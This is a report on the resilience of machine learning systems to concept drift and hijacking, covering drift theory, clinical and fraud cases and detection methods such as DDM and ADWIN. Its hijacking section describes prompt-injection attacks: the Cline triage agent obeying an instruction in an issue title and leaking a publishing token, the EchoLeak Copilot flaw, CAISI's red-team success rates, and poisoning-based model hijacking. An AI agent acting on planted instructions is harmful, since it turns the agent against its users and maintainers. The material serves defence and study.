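# Resilience of machine learning systems to concept drift and hijacking: mechanisms, safeguards and governance

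## What drift and hijacking are, and what resilience means

Concept drift and hijacking can each make a machine learning system that passed its tests stop behaving as it did then. In concept drift, the world changes, so what the system learned from past data no longer holds. In hijacking, an outsider makes the system serve a purpose that its owner or user never intended. Resilience is the ability to withstand either disturbance, notice it, limit the harm and return to acceptable performance.

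### Training, testing and deployment

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A classifier, for instance, is a model that sorts cases into categories. Its developers collect past cases, each with a correct answer called a label, such as whether a patient developed sepsis. For each case, the model computes a probability for every possible label. A formula called the loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the recorded labels, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. Given a new case, the trained model outputs the label with the highest probability.

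Most models stop learning after training. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide the Alan Turing Institute published for the British public sector, describes the typical trained system as a static model of the world, built from historical data and with fixed parameters.

Before releasing a model, developers test it on labelled cases that they kept out of training. If it gets 90% of them right, they expect it to get about 90% of future cases right too. This holds only if future cases resemble the test cases, both in their mix and in how inputs relate to the correct answers. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* states this condition statistically, as a requirement that training data and future data come from the same underlying distribution. Most earlier studies of COVID-19 models tested them on randomly drawn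 samples, so the training and test cases came from the same period. Such a test cannot detect change over time, however large the sample.

Deployment means using the model on live cases, usually after a hospital committee, regulator, product manager or someone similar has reviewed the test results and approved it. Those results describe past performance. According to *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, developers have built and evaluated most clinical risk models on retrospective data, and researchers have studied their live performance too little. Live performance is also harder to measure because the label often arrives late. For example, a lender may wait many months to learn whether a borrower repaid. A good test result is therefore strong evidence about performance under conditions like those of the test, and weaker evidence as conditions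 change.

### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct output. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) called it a "non stationary learning problem over time". It differs from data drift, a change in the inputs themselves, which may or may not alter the correct answers. A hospital has data drift when it starts admitting older patients, and concept drift when the same symptoms come to indicate a different disease.

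One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff in American hospitals to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at Michigan and at hospitals in three other health systems (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% or 10% of patients triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after it, 21% did. The number of alerts per day had risen by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

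The extra alerts probably arose in part because a new disease had broken the link between signs such as fever and bacterial sepsis, but the number of alerts cannot establish this because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether they were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. If so, the inputs had drifted but the relationships the model had learned still held. The nurses could see that something had changed, but identifying the kind of change would have required checking the alerts against the patients' actual diagnoses.

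Drift can occur without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model trained on records from 2008–2010 and used on intensive-care patients admitted in 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have on patients from 2008–2010. Ward staff would not notice a difference of that size from one week to the next.

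The causes can be just as ordinary. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital data, traced shifts at one hospital to a change in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to look for heart damage, but the study found no data shift there.

### Hijacking

"Hijacking" refers to two very different techniques. The case below is an example of the newer one and involves an AI agent, which is a language-model-based system that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line.

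Cline is an open-source coding assistant. Its maintainers used an AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that the public filed on GitHub, which hosts its code. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays an account from the grith.ai blog, an attacker wrote an instruction into the title of an issue. The agent treated the title as a command and carried it out, which gave the attacker a token, a credential for publishing new versions of Cline on the npm software registry. Plushcap's summary of Cline's own post-mortem also traces the weakness to the issue-sorting agent, and adds that misconfigured access permissions let outsiders run code through it.

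On 17 February 2026, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used the token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records a single altered file, which caused every installation of that version to also install OpenClaw, described by The Hacker News (2026) as a self-hosted autonomous AI agent. OpenClaw was not malicious, and the harm was small, either by luck or by the attacker's choice. The maintainers published a corrected version about eight hours later, after roughly 4,000 downloads.

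The attacker hijacked the sorting agent. Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means placing instructions in material that an agent reads so that it carries out the attacker's task. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, current agents generally receive the developer's trusted instructions and outside data in one combined input, with no clear separation between them. An email or web page can therefore contain text that the agent acts on as if its user had typed it.

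An attack can succeed even if the user makes no mistake. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could have used the flaw to extract data without a single click from the victim. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it.

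Model hijacking is the older technical term. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) introduced it in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* to describe an attack that repurposes someone else's trained model for a different task without the owner noticing. The attacker adds disguised examples to the training data, so the model learns the extra task alongside its own. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an outsider turns a harmless public image classifier into a face-recognition service for pornographic films. The owner pays for the hosting and may take the blame. The model must still perform its original task well, since a drop in accuracy would reveal the attack.

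Model hijacking happens during training, requires access to the training data, and changes the model's parameters. Agent hijacking happens during use and does not change the parameters, so a developer who compared the agent's model before and after the attack would find no difference.

Several neighbouring problems fall outside the term:

- **Sabotage through data poisoning.** Poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Salem and colleagues use it as their means of entry, but an attacker who poisons data only to make a model less accurate has damaged it without putting it to work.
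- **Theft of a model.** Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, describe attackers who query a model through its public interface and use the answers to build a working copy. The owner loses something valuable, yet the original goes on doing what it did before.
- **Theft of an account or credential.** The Cline case contains one. Had the attacker found the publishing token on a developer's laptop, the same unauthorised version could have gone out with no AI system hijacked at all.
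- **An ordinary wrong answer.** A model that is right nine times in ten is wrong the tenth time, and whoever approved it knew that. An error of this kind needs neither an outsider nor a change in the world.

### Failure without an alarm

Conventional software often fails visibly, by crashing or returning an error message. But a classifier that receives an input unlike anything in its training still outputs a label, in the usual format and at the usual speed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" when their inputs change. A hijacked agent also fails silently, because it carries out a planted instruction using the same operations as a legitimate one. In both cases the system departs from its approved behaviour but keeps running and reports no fault, as happened at Michigan, where nurses raised the alarm.

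There is little data on how often this happens. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a preprint, examines 36 publicly documented AI incidents and classes 19 of them (53%) as silent. The median time to detection was 120 hours for model drift, against 2 hours for failures of infrastructure such as servers. But each of those two classes has only four real incidents, and the collection favours cases that did documented harm, so the figures do not give a base rate for deployed systems.

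Drift and hijacking look alike from inside the system, but they have to be predicted differently because only hijacking is the work of an attacker. The doctors who changed their testing habits were not trying to get past a model. An organisation can therefore use its own record to predict drift. If its data have shifted every couple of years, it can schedule its reviews to match. The record does not help predict a pandemic, but it is a fair guide to the slow and seasonal changes that make up much of ordinary drift.

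A system with a good record against hijacking may only have avoided determined attackers so far. CAISI tested an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which had been among the best at resisting known attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts. CAISI's staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to devise attacks for that particular model, and the best of these succeeded against the same agent in 81% of attempts. Repeating an attack also helps the attacker. Over a separate set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The model is now old, but the reasoning still applies because attackers will look for whatever the last round of tests missed. More people may also be looking, as *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt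 Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals are developing tools for the purpose.

Drift and hijacking can be hard to tell apart. An attacker may feed a system false data that imitate drift, and Moskalenko and colleagues warn that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish such data from real drift.

### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to keep performing as intended when inputs or conditions vary. Official texts use the word loosely. CAISI calls a model robust when it resists attacks. Leslie defines robustness more broadly, as reliable and accurate functioning under harsh conditions, including attacks, data poisoning and mistakes by the people who implement a system. But he lists attacks under "security and robustness" and concept drift under "accuracy and reliability", so a reader who searched his guide only for robustness would miss its advice on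 drift.

The meaning of "resilience" also varies widely. In a review of research on AI systems, Moskalenko and colleagues found that some studies used the term to mean resistance to adversarial attacks and others resistance to hardware faults, while one study of adaptation to drift compared only how fast performance recovered. In their view, a resilient system must be robust, detect disturbances, degrade gracefully (keep its core functions going while it sheds the rest), recover quickly and improve from the experience. They draw on a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report on natural disasters, which divides resilience into preparing, absorbing, recovering and adapting.

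The following chapters divide resilience slightly differently, into withstanding, detecting, containing and recovering. Detection is separate because drift and hijacking, unlike a flood, give no obvious sign that they have happened.

A robust system withstands a disturbance, meaning that it keeps working acceptably throughout. The sepsis model may not have done so in the spring of 2020, and Cline's sorting agent did not when it processed the planted title. Detection means noticing that behaviour has departed from what somebody approved, whether through monitoring software or a complaint. Containment limits the damage in the meantime. Michigan paused the alerts, which also stopped any that were still correct, and Cline's maintainers revoked the token and marked the bad version as deprecated. Recovery restores acceptable performance and, where possible, removes the cause. Cline published a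 clean version and replaced its old method of authorising releases.

Some containment has to be in place beforehand. An agent that sorts issues needs to read them and attach labels. If Cline's agent had been able to do only that, the planted instruction could have caused little worse than a mislabelled issue.

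## How concept drift makes a deployed model wrong

A model with fixed parameters can still get worse, because its error rate depends on the cases it receives as well as on its parameters. Researchers describe those cases with a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which gives the probability of each combination of inputs X and correct label Y. For a model that screens card payments, X is everything the bank records about a payment and Y is whether the payment was fraudulent.

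### The formal definition

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call the joint distribution itself the "concept". On their definition, drift has occurred between two times, t and u, whenever

P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y)

The joint distribution is the product of two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given input, which is the relation a classifier learns. Drift can come from a change in either or both.

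Writers disagree about what "concept drift" means. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift: A Review*, noted that more and more publications use it for any change in the joint distribution, and they did the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, reserve it for a change in P(Y|X). In the broad sense, concept drift can occur without making a model less accurate. From here on, the term means a change in P(Y|X).

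If only P(X) changes, researchers call the change covariate shift or virtual drift. Lu and colleagues point out that it does not move the decision boundary, the line between inputs that deserve different labels. Accuracy can still fall. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 85% of older patients. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, overall accuracy falls from 93% to 90%, even though the relationship between symptoms and diagnoses has not changed.

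An outcome can also become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Dolin and colleagues call this label shift: P(Y) changes, but people with flu look the way people with flu always have, so P(X|Y) stays the same. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) also treats a change in P(Y) as a separate type, and adds that whole categories may appear or vanish. But P(Y) cannot change alone, as Webb and colleagues observe. It is the average of P(Y|X) over all inputs, so at least one of the two factors must have moved. Bayes' rule gives the effect of label shift on P(Y|X):

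odds of fraud given X = [P(X|fraud) / P(X|honest)] × [P(fraud) / P(honest)]

If fraud rises from 2% to 4% of payments, the last term goes from 1/49 to 1/24, so the odds of fraud roughly double for every kind of payment. A payment that used to have a 10% risk of fraud now has a risk of about 18%. A model that still outputs 10% ranks payments in the right order, but its probabilities are too low.

P(Y|X) can also change because the same inputs have come to mean something else. Webb and colleagues give the example of tax law, where a change in the law changes the characteristics of a compliant taxpayer. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* gives a similar example from radiology, where a hospital may revise which visible signs count as disease, so the correct label for an identical scan changes. More training data from before the change would not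 have prevented the model's errors.

Some accuracy lost to concept drift cannot be recovered. If the chance of fraud for one type of payment falls from 95% to 70%, "fraud" is still the best guess, but the error rate on that type rises from 5% to 30%. Retraining recovers accuracy only where the best guess has changed or where new inputs can distinguish the cases.

### A worked example: payment fraud

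A bank processes 100,000 payments, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest payments. Then the fraudsters change their method, and the model catches only 60%. For comparison, the last column of the table shows what happens if fraud doubles but the fraudsters' method stays the same.

| | At approval | New fraud method | Twice as much fraud |
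|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Frauds caught | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 800 | 400 |
| Honest payments flagged | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,800 |
| All flags | 6,700 | 6,100 | 8,400 |
| Overall error rate | 5.1% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

The new method quadruples the number of missed frauds but raises the overall error rate by only 0.6 percentage points, because most of the errors are the 4,900 false alarms. The error rate is a poor guide here anyway, because a model that never flagged anything would have an error rate of 2%. The number of flags falls by 9%, which the staff who check them might attribute to normal weekly variation.

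When fraud doubles, the model works as well as before and misses half as many frauds as it does under the new fraud method. The doubling looks more alarming because it raises the number of flags by a quarter.

The new method changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). P(X) changes only slightly, because only 600 payments in 100,000 have moved from the kind that the model flags to the kind that it passes. P(Y|X) changes because the fraud rate among the payments it passes rises from 1 in 467 to 1 in 117. The bank can see this second change only once it learns which payments were fraudulent, perhaps weeks later when customers complain. This delay shapes most methods of detecting drift.

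### Causes that the data do not show

The same statistical change can have different causes. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) object that defining drift in terms of P(X,Y) hides which part of the process that generates the data has changed, and they classify drift by that part instead.

One example is a treatment that doctors give mostly to severely ill patients. Severity affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers, but the data do not include it. In a hypothetical case, 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases recover with treatment. If half the treated patients are severe cases, 70% of the treated group recover, but if a harsher season raises that share to 80%, only 58% do. This is concept drift because P(Y|X) has changed for any model whose inputs include the treatment but not the severity, even though the treatment works as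 well as before.

In another of their examples, the drug's effect itself weakens because patients build up resistance. Recovery among treated patients falls in both cases, but a hospital should respond to the first problem by recording severity and to the second by reconsidering the dose. Barboza and colleagues note that when the hidden factor is unobserved, observational data alone cannot establish that the treatment's effect has stayed the same.

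The researchers also built a generator of artificial data and found that drifts with different causes left different statistical patterns. They knew each cause because they had chosen it, but a hospital would have to infer the cause from the pattern, which is harder.

### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift

Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a single point. This can happen when a hospital adopts a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases, whose codes it uses to record diagnoses. Drift of this sort is easy to date. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) note in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that a model built on diagnoses from the ninth edition may be inaccurate in a hospital that has adopted the tenth.

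In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and observations come increasingly from the new one (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026). The adoption of statins, which lower cholesterol, is a plausible example. Finlayson and colleagues report that statins made models that predict heart disease less accurate. Doctors adopt a drug patient by patient, so for years such a model would have estimated risk well for some patients and overestimated it for a growing number of others.

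In incremental drift, a single distribution shifts in small steps, without the mixture found in gradual drift or a clear before and after. Growing resistance to a drug is an example, since no month differs much from the one before. Žliobaitė separated incremental from gradual drift because earlier writers had used one word for both, and noted that observers see incremental drift only over a longer period.

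In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the example of public transport, which people use differently on workdays and at weekends. According to Lu and colleagues, researchers studying the other three types of drift try to limit the loss of accuracy and recover quickly, while those studying recurring drift try to find the best-matching old concept. An operator that has kept a model trained on the earlier distribution may therefore not need to train a new one.

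Webb and colleagues consider these labels, especially "gradual", too vague and propose measurements instead. Magnitude is the distance between the distributions at the start and end of a period. Path length is the total distance the distribution moves during that period, and rate is the speed of change at a given moment. A purely seasonal pattern has a magnitude close to zero from one January to the next but a large path length. A reviewer who checked a model only in January would find nothing wrong, even if it failed every summer.

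The magnitude of drift is also a poor measure of harm. One common measure of magnitude is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The new fraud method has quadrupled missed frauds, but its magnitude is 0.6% if the bank sorts its payments only by whether they are fraudulent and whether the model flags them.

### Measured cases

The cases with figures for a loss of accuracy all predate 2025, and none involves a language model. They still show how much evidence is needed to establish that drift has harmed a model.

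There is limited evidence that drift caused the spurious alerts from the University of Michigan's sepsis model. Finlayson and colleagues attributed them to changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the pandemic, a change in P(X), and wrote that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had fundamentally altered, a change in P(Y|X). One of them chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off, so the account is first-hand, but it is a letter to a journal and gives no accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues, who published four months later and shared an author with the letter, wrote only that dataset shift could have caused the increase in alerts. Their counts show that the share of patients triggering alerts rose a little further, to 23%, and was still at that level a week later, when the counts end.

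The model had also been weak before the pandemic. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 63%, compared with the 76–83% that Epic, its developer, had reported. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so guessing scores 50%.

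The labels partly explain the model's problems. Epic's developers had dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that staff had already recognised. This design fault was present from the first day, and nobody can say how much drift added to the problems in April 2020.

Proving drift requires taking the same measurement on the same model at two different times. The intensive-care study of 2008–2019 did this and found the modest decline already described.

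*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death around the time of surgery. In the first wave, the hospital performed fewer planned operations, its patients were sicker, and a larger share of them came from departments with more urgent work. This sudden drift had almost completely reversed after the second wave, but anaesthetists continued to record a standard rating of patients' fitness for surgery more often than before.

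The same paper cites work by Duckworth and colleagues on a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. After the pandemic began, the model's AUC fell, but its area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, rose. The admission rate had changed, which affects the two measures differently, so whether the model had got worse depended on which measure the hospital used.

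Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for decay across many models at once. Their 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, delays at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the closing prices of 11 shares. On each they trained four standard kinds of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, always with one year of data. They then ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each with a random training date, t₀, and a random age, dT, at which they tested the model. For each run they calculated a relative error:

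E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training.

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined slowly, while others stayed accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly. In some, the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened. Errors on flight delays and clinic waits rose and fell yearly, although the data showed no seasonal pattern.

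The 91% may include declines too small to matter, because the paper gives no threshold for counting a combination as degraded. The figure also comes from models that predicted quantities such as temperature rather than categories, and from replays of old records rather than live deployments. However, Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes and models that started out poor, so they did not pick cases where degradation would be easy to find.

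Vela and colleagues conclude that this "ageing" is a separate phenomenon from drift, because on one dataset a linear model stayed accurate for years while a neural network broke down after one. The comparison shows that some models are far more sensitive than others, but not that ageing occurs without drift. If neither the model nor P(X,Y) changes, the expected error cannot change either, so an error that rises steadily with age implies that the distribution has moved. They had ruled out only visible jumps in the quantity they were predicting, so small shifts and changes in P(Y|X) remain possible. For practical purposes, they are still right that the size of a change in the data is not enough to predict how well a particular model will cope with it.

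*Dyport*, a benchmark for models that propose biomedical hypotheses, also found that every model trained on data up to 2015 got gradually worse over test years from 2016 to 2022.

Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on diagnosing shifts than on measuring them. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) review 94 studies of monitoring and stress that many shifts are harmless. In their example, a shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and its records suddenly show fewer visits from younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers explains the drop, the shop can ignore it. If a competitor's sale has changed how young customers behave, the shop should retrain the model. If the data format has silently changed, the model is fine and the data feed needs repair.

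Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They add that clinicians usually check performance by hand and sporadically, and that averages can hide worsening performance for one group of patients. If so, the shortage of recent measurements is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because few organisations collect the data that would reveal it.

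### Language models and agents

A language model's parameters reflect text written before a cut-off date. If a government changes a tax rate after that date, the same question, "What is the rate?", has a new correct answer. This is a change in P(Y|X), so outdated knowledge fits the narrow definition of concept drift.

Whether a changed fact causes concept drift depends on what counts as input. If the system pastes the current tax table into the prompt, the changed fact becomes part of the input, X. The model then has to read an unfamiliar table, which is a change in inputs, but the right answer still follows from the table in the same way. This is why search tools help with outdated knowledge, provided that the model uses them instead of answering from memory.

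A supplier can also replace the language model behind an online service without announcing it. The customer then gets different answers to the same requests, and instructions that worked with the old version may fail. The model has changed while P(X,Y) has stayed the same, so this is not concept drift in either sense. Leest and colleagues use the term "prediction drift" for a change in the distribution of a model's outputs, which describes what the customer sees. Unlike concept drift, this change can be reversed if the supplier restores the old version. However, if the customer passes the language model's output to a second model, the second model's inputs have drifted, even though nothing outside the system has changed.

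Agents also face changes in their tools, for instance when a booking website rearranges its forms or a software library renames a command. The same user request (X) then requires a different sequence of actions (Y), which is concept drift, usually of the sudden kind.

The other source is memory. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks brings them into later ones, so it may handle two identical requests differently if they arrive a month apart. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists accumulated memory among the ways an AI system can adapt after deployment, and discusses the resulting changes as "runtime behavioral drift". The notes are part of what the language model reads, so formally its inputs have changed, although the correct response to the request may not have. This is data drift in which the agent writes some of its own inputs.

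Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, tries to measure such changes with the Agent Stability Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the recent behaviour of a group of cooperating agents with their first 20 interactions. The index combines 12 components in four groups: response consistency (30% of the total), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and "behavioral boundaries" (20%), which covers answer length, new kinds of error and how often a human has to intervene. Rath reports that systems with an index above 0.85 completed 87.3% of their tasks, compared with 50.6% for systems that had fallen below 0.70.

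All these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents. Rath modelled the workflows on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and the simulation's parameters determined which answers counted as correct. The decline therefore reflects Rath's assumptions about how agents decay and cannot show whether real agents decay that way. The paper is inconsistent about this, because its list of limitations describes data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation periods of up to 18 months, which suggest that real systems were observed.

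The index has problems of its own:

- Human intervention is one of its components. Rath then reports that humans intervene about three times as often in systems with a low index, which is partly true by construction.
- The cut-off varies. Rath uses 0.85 for detectable drift, 0.75 for raising an alarm and 0.70 for a system that has drifted.
- The components include edit distances and a chi-squared statistic, which have different scales, and Rath does not explain how to convert them to a common one.
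- Some simulated workflows had only five interactions, too few for the 20-interaction baseline.

A more basic problem is that the index measures change rather than error. An agent that is wrong in the same way from its first day scores as stable, and an agent that finds a better method loses points.

The mechanisms Rath proposes are more credible than the numbers. A long history can fill an agent's input with irrelevant material, and because the agent's outputs become later inputs, a small flaw in its behaviour can reinforce itself. Rath concedes that these explanations are partly speculative. Testing them would require running real agents on several hundred tasks with known answers and clearing the memory of half the agents at intervals.

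## How drift is detected, and which changes go unseen

Most drift detectors compare recent cases with older ones and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. When labels are available, a detector can compare the model's error rate in the two periods. Otherwise it can compare only the inputs and quantities computed from them, such as the model's outputs, so it misses some changes that make the model wrong without altering the inputs.

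### Detectors that use labels

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) sorts the detectors that track a model's errors into three families. Statistical process control is a technique from factory quality control. Windowing compares older and newer stretches of data, and ensembles combine several models or detectors.

A well-known example of the first family is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After each prediction, DDM receives the correct label and updates two numbers. One is p, the share of wrong predictions among the n cases so far. The other is the standard error of p, the typical size of its chance fluctuations:

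s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

DDM also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s at the moment when their sum was lowest. They are a record of the model at its best. Once more than 30 cases have arrived, DDM applies two rules:

- **Warning:** p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- **Alarm:** p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

After a warning, DDM stores the new cases. If an alarm follows, DDM trains a replacement model on them. If the error rate falls instead, it treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

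Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with known changes. On one of them, a neural network that kept learning ended with an error rate of 35.1% without DDM and 0.2% with it. A perceptron, a much simpler model, gained little from DDM on most of the datasets and did slightly worse on three. The researchers also tested DDM on real electricity prices from New South Wales. A decision tree with DDM had an error rate of 10.4% on the last day of data, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on the whole history. But nobody knows whether or when those prices drifted, so the result shows that discarding old data helped, not that the alarms were right.

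### How many labelled cases an alarm takes

In the payment-fraud example, the overall error rate rose from 5.1% to 5.7%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the bank applies DDM's alarm rule to two samples of equal size, one from before the change and one from after.

| Labelled cases in each sample | s_min | Alarm threshold (p_min + 3·s_min) | p + s after the change | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
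| 1,000 | 0.70 points | 7.19% | 6.43% | No |
| 10,000 | 0.22 points | 5.76% | 5.93% | Yes |

The alarm becomes possible at about 5,100 cases per sample. Even with 10,000 cases, it is not certain, because the observed error rate will vary around 5.7%. If the earlier sample showed exactly 5.1%, the rule would raise an alarm about three-quarters of the time.

The full method is slower than this simplified version because p averages over every case since the model started. Suppose that errors arrive exactly at the expected rates. After 10,000 cases at 5.1%, the threshold is 5.76%. If the error rate then rises to 5.7%, DDM never raises an alarm, because p approaches 5.7% but never exceeds it, while s shrinks. After 100,000 cases at 5.1%, the threshold is only 5.31%, and DDM raises an alarm about 33,000 cases after the same rise.

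The bank would do much better to track missed frauds separately. Its model used to miss 10% of them and now misses 40%. A sample of 2,000 payments contains about 40 frauds, which puts the alarm threshold for the miss rate at 24%. After the change, p + s is 48%, well above the threshold. The overall error rate in the same 2,000 payments would trigger only a warning, because most of the errors are honest payments wrongly flagged as fraud.

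Gama and colleagues cite work by Klinkenberg that tracked accuracy, recall and precision separately. Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Tracking recall requires many labelled payments because only the frauds count towards the sample. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, the bank would need 30,000 labelled payments to collect 30 frauds.

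### Adaptive windowing

A detector that uses only the last few hundred cases reacts quickly but mistakes noise for drift. Using many thousands makes it steadier but slower. *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams* (Bifet and Gavaldà) describes ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, which adjusts the number of recent cases it uses to suit the data.

ADWIN keeps a window W of recent results, for instance 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one. As new results arrive, it tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part, W₀, and a newer part, W₁. If their averages differ by more than a cut-off, it drops the older part, and this counts as an alarm. The cut-off is

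ε_cut = √[(1/2m) × ln(4|W|/δ)], where 1/m = 1/|W₀| + 1/|W₁|

Here |W| is the number of results in the window, and δ is the false-alarm probability the operator accepts at each step. The paper prints a value of m twice as large, but the formula is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the smaller value given here.

ADWIN has two guarantees. If the true average has stayed constant, the probability of an alarm at any one step is at most δ. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than twice the cut-off, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at least 1 − δ. Both guarantees assume that cases are independent, which is doubtful for patients on the same ward during an outbreak. The first guarantee also limits the probability of a false alarm only at each step, so it still allows many false alarms over a year.

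The formula is conservative. With δ at 1%, a rise in errors from 5.1% to 5.7% exceeds the cut-off only once each part of the window holds about 550,000 cases. The rise in missed frauds from 10% to 40% does so with about 130 frauds in each part. Software versions usually need fewer cases because they use a tighter formula based on the observed variance, which is small when errors are rare.

### Late and missing labels

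DDM and ADWIN work best when each label arrives right after the prediction. Suppose instead the bank handles 10,000 payments a week and learns six weeks later which ones were fraudulent. A detector that needs 10,000 labelled cases would then raise its alarm seven weeks after the fraudsters changed their method. By then the bank would have missed 420 more frauds than usual.

Labels that arrive at different speeds also distort the error rate. Staff may check a flagged payment within days, but a missed fraud looks like an honest payment until the customer complains. If the bank counts every payment without a complaint as honest, the latest weeks will always look better than they were. It can avoid most of this distortion by leaving payments out of the count until they are six weeks old, but the error rate will then lag by six weeks.

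Some labels never become available. For example, a lender cannot find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so it can measure its model's errors only among those it accepted.

### How the detectors compare

Researchers seldom know when real data drifted, which makes it hard to check whether an alarm was right. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* addresses this by shuffling seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then introducing a change at a random point. One version relabels all cases of one class as another, which changes P(Y|X) without changing the inputs. The paper scores 14 detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

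When the labels changed suddenly, the best detector, SEED, had an average F1 of only 0.37. ADWIN scored 0.16 and DDM 0.09. GMA caught every change, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false. EWMA, which was designed to let operators control the rate of false alarms, caught at most 10% of sudden changes of any type in this benchmark.

These scores may be optimistic for live use, because the labels arrived immediately and the authors had tuned each detector on the other datasets. However, the monitored model kept learning from every new case, which could make drift harder to detect because the error rate could recover before a detector had enough evidence. A model with fixed parameters would keep making errors, giving a detector more time.

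*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared 10 detectors on 16 datasets, using default settings, and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but prone to false alarms. DDM raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly.

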